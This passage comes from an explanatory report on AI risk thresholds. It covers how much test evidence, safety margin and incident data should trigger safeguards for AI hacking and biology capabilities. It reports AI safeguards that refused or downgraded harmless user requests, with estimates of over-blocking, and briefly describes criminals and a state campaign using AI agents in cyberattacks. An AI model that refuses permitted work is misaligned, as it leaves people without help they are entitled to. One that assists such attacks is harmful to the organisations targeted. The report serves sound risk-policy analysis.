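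One success would trigger this rule, because the bottom of the interval is above zero after any success. That seems reasonable for such a difficult task if someone checks the run for cheating. The greater risk is a miss, since a model that succeeds 5% of the time will fail ten attempts in a row about 60% of the time. Ten failures are compatible with a true rate as high as 26%, and a developer with no successes should also report that upper figure. The fixed token budget makes models easier to compare, but Anterola and colleagues note that success rates were still rising at 100 million tokens, so attackers who use more tokens could do better.

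### Different margins for different threats

The cost rule also determines how wide a safety margin should be. The next table shows the lowest test score at which a developer should add safeguards, using the same corrections as the worked example and a danger level of 50%.

| Cost of a miss ÷ cost of a false alarm | Score that triggers safeguards | If both ranges are twice as wide |
|---|---|---|
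| 3 | 39% | 30% |
| 10 | 30% | 15% |
| 100 | 18% | 5% |
| 1,000 | 12% | 2% |

With an *r* of 10, the margin is 20 points, from 30% to 50%. If the ranges are twice as wide, the margin grows to 35 points. A single margin for every threat would therefore be too wide for some and too narrow for others.

Biology probably needs a wider margin than most kinds of hacking, because an outbreak could be far worse than a typical break-in and the evidence about real conditions comes from a few trials. Defenders can often fix a software flaw within days, and they see enough attacks to correct a bad estimate. Some hacking, such as an attack on a power grid, may need a margin as wide as biology's.

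At the bottom right of the table, a model triggers safeguards by passing just 2% of the tasks. The developer learns very little from a test used this way, since almost any capable model will reach that threshold. At that point, better evidence would be more useful than another adjustment to the threshold.

How a developer releases a model also affects the margin. Anterola and colleagues estimate the expected harm from each kind of attack by multiplying the number of attempts per year, the chance that an attempt succeeds and the harm per success. They subtract the harm that would happen without AI, then multiply the result by a factor for how exposed the model is. The factor is 1 for public access through the developer's servers and lower for access limited to approved customers. It can be higher than 1 for open weights because users can copy the model and remove its safeguards.

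Anterola and colleagues tried this on hacking, starting from an estimate that cybercrime costs about $500 billion a year, with a 90% range from $100 billion to $1 trillion. To keep the extra expected harm below $1 billion a year, a developer would have to reduce exposure to about 1.5% of the level under public access. They chose many of the inputs themselves and present the results as illustrative. Even so, the calculation shows what an auditor would need to measure, such as how often unapproved people get access. For biology, they found the evidence too thin to support any figure.

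### Retesting and real incidents

A margin that was wide enough at release can become too narrow even if the model doesn't change. If someone publishes a better scaffold and the best estimate of the elicitation factor rises from 2 to 3, the chance of danger in the worked example rises from 9% to 24%. Developers should retest when elicitation improves as well as when they release a new model. They should re-estimate the effect of real conditions at the same time, because a scaffold that helps on the test may not help elsewhere. Nobody can recall an open-weight model, so the margin set at its release has to allow for likely improvements in elicitation.

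Real incidents provide a check that doesn't depend on proxy tasks. *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) proposes combining them with test results in a Bayesian network, a diagram of linked probabilities that analysts update as evidence arrives. It describes a criminal with limited technical skills who used an AI coding agent in 2025 to steal data from 17 organisations in a month and demand ransoms. Later that year, according to Anthropic, AI carried out 80–90% of the tactical work in a Chinese state-sponsored spying campaign. These cases are better evidence of what attackers can do with AI than a puzzle score, though they don't show how many other attackers tried and failed.

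A period without incidents is reassuring only if people would have noticed one. Suppose a hacking model has a 9% chance of being dangerous. If it is, there is a 60% chance that someone will record a serious incident within six months, and if it isn't, the chance is 5%. Six months without a recorded incident would reduce the chance of danger to about 4%. A dangerous biology model might have only a 10% chance of causing a recorded incident in that time. With the other figures unchanged, six quiet months would reduce the chance of danger only from 9% to 8.6%.

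Developers can also look for attempts that haven't yet caused harm. *Anthropic report* (Gounder, 2026) discusses five cases that Anthropic published in September 2026, in which scientists used Claude for research that could have supported biological weapons development. Such cases are evidence that people seek this kind of help, but they don't establish that the scientists intended harm or that the model made them more likely to succeed.

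An incident-reporting system needs a clear definition of what to report and enough staff to investigate. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) cites an estimate that mandatory reporting of cyber incidents in the United States will cost billions of dollars over ten years, but says the benefits are likely to be far larger. But for the worst threats, incident reports can only supplement a threshold, because the first incident might be the catastrophe the threshold was meant to prevent.

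### The case against wide margins

Wide margins have real drawbacks, many of which fall on people who use AI for harmless work. When the biology safeguards on Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 flagged a user's question, the system switched to a less capable model. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) announced an update that reduced these switches by about 85% in testing. Users should see far fewer on everyday questions, such as what a lab result means. For hacking, Anthropic chose a "wider safety margin" for Fable 5.1 because the model was more capable, and accepts that its safeguards will block some harmless requests.

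Some critics think that the benefits lost to precaution outweigh the risks, because the benefits of AI, such as better medicine, are concrete and predictable, while the catastrophes are remote and speculative. *Confronting Catastrophic Risk* (2025) sets out this argument before answering it. *Dark Speculation* (2025) raises the related question of what happens if a regulator dramatically overestimates the probability or severity of a disaster. The cost rule has no protection against this, since anyone can justify almost any restriction by making *r* large enough.

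People may also learn to ignore alarms. *Effects of Trust, Self-Confidence, and Feedback on the Use of Decision Automation* explains that designers of safety systems usually set alarm thresholds very low to avoid missing anything, and that operators can become slower to respond after many false alarms. The problem is worst when the danger is rare. *Detecting Bioterror Attacks by Screening Blood Donors* calculates that a test wrongly flagging 1% of safe donations would produce 139,000 false alarms a year in the United States. If there were one attack a year, the test would correctly flag only 3.7 donations.

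Evidence on whether false alarms make people ignore warnings is mixed. *Can unreliable auditory hazard warnings help the driver?* cites driving studies in which frequent false alarms reduced compliance, and others in which they made little difference. The blood-donor calculation applies much better to software that screens millions of mostly harmless conversations than to a test of the model itself. A developer releases only a few major models a year, so even a very cautious threshold can't produce thousands of false alarms. A few false alarms could still damage trust, particularly if each one delays a product.

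The main reply to the critics is that misses can cost so much more than false alarms that a cautious system is better even if most of its alarms are false. Ardid, Dempsey and colleagues (2026), in *Socio-economic value of data-driven eruption forecasts*, tested this on past volcanic eruptions. For Whakaari in New Zealand, they assumed that a false alarm costs $0.5 million and that one missed eruption in five costs $20 million, so a miss costs $4 million on average, eight times as much as a false alarm. Acting on the forecasts would have reduced total losses by more than 30%, compared with never acting. At Ontake in Japan, where an eruption killed 63 people in 2014, acting on them would have prevented about 90% of the losses despite 40 false alarms.

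The volcano study doesn't support unlimited caution. At Whakaari, false alarms caused most of the losses when the threshold was very low, and Ardid and colleagues favour cautious thresholds only if the authorities can keep the public's trust. The Ontake result comes from a single eruption and assumes that people would have acted on the forecast in time. Closing a hiking trail for a few days is also much less disruptive than restricting a widely used AI model for months.

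*Lessons from complexity theory for AI governance* (2025) argues that cost-benefit analysis, which the critics appeal to, can favour precaution when failures spread from one system to another, as they might if AI helped to run a power grid. False alarms are also often easier to reverse than missed dangers. Anthropic could relax Fable 5's biology safeguards two-thirds of the way through the year, but nobody can recall a stolen model or undo an outbreak.

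Each response to an alarm should have its own threshold, because how bad a false alarm is depends on the response. Much of the disagreement comes from treating an alarm as a choice between normal release and a ban. Suppose a miss is 100 times as bad as some unnecessary extra monitoring, but only three times as bad as withdrawing a harmless model. The developer should then start monitoring when the chance of danger reaches 1%, and withdraw the model only at 25%. The model in the worked example, with a 9% chance of being dangerous, would stay available under closer monitoring while the developer ran a realistic trial. The developer should also state in advance which trial results would let it relax the monitoring, and which would make it withdraw the model.
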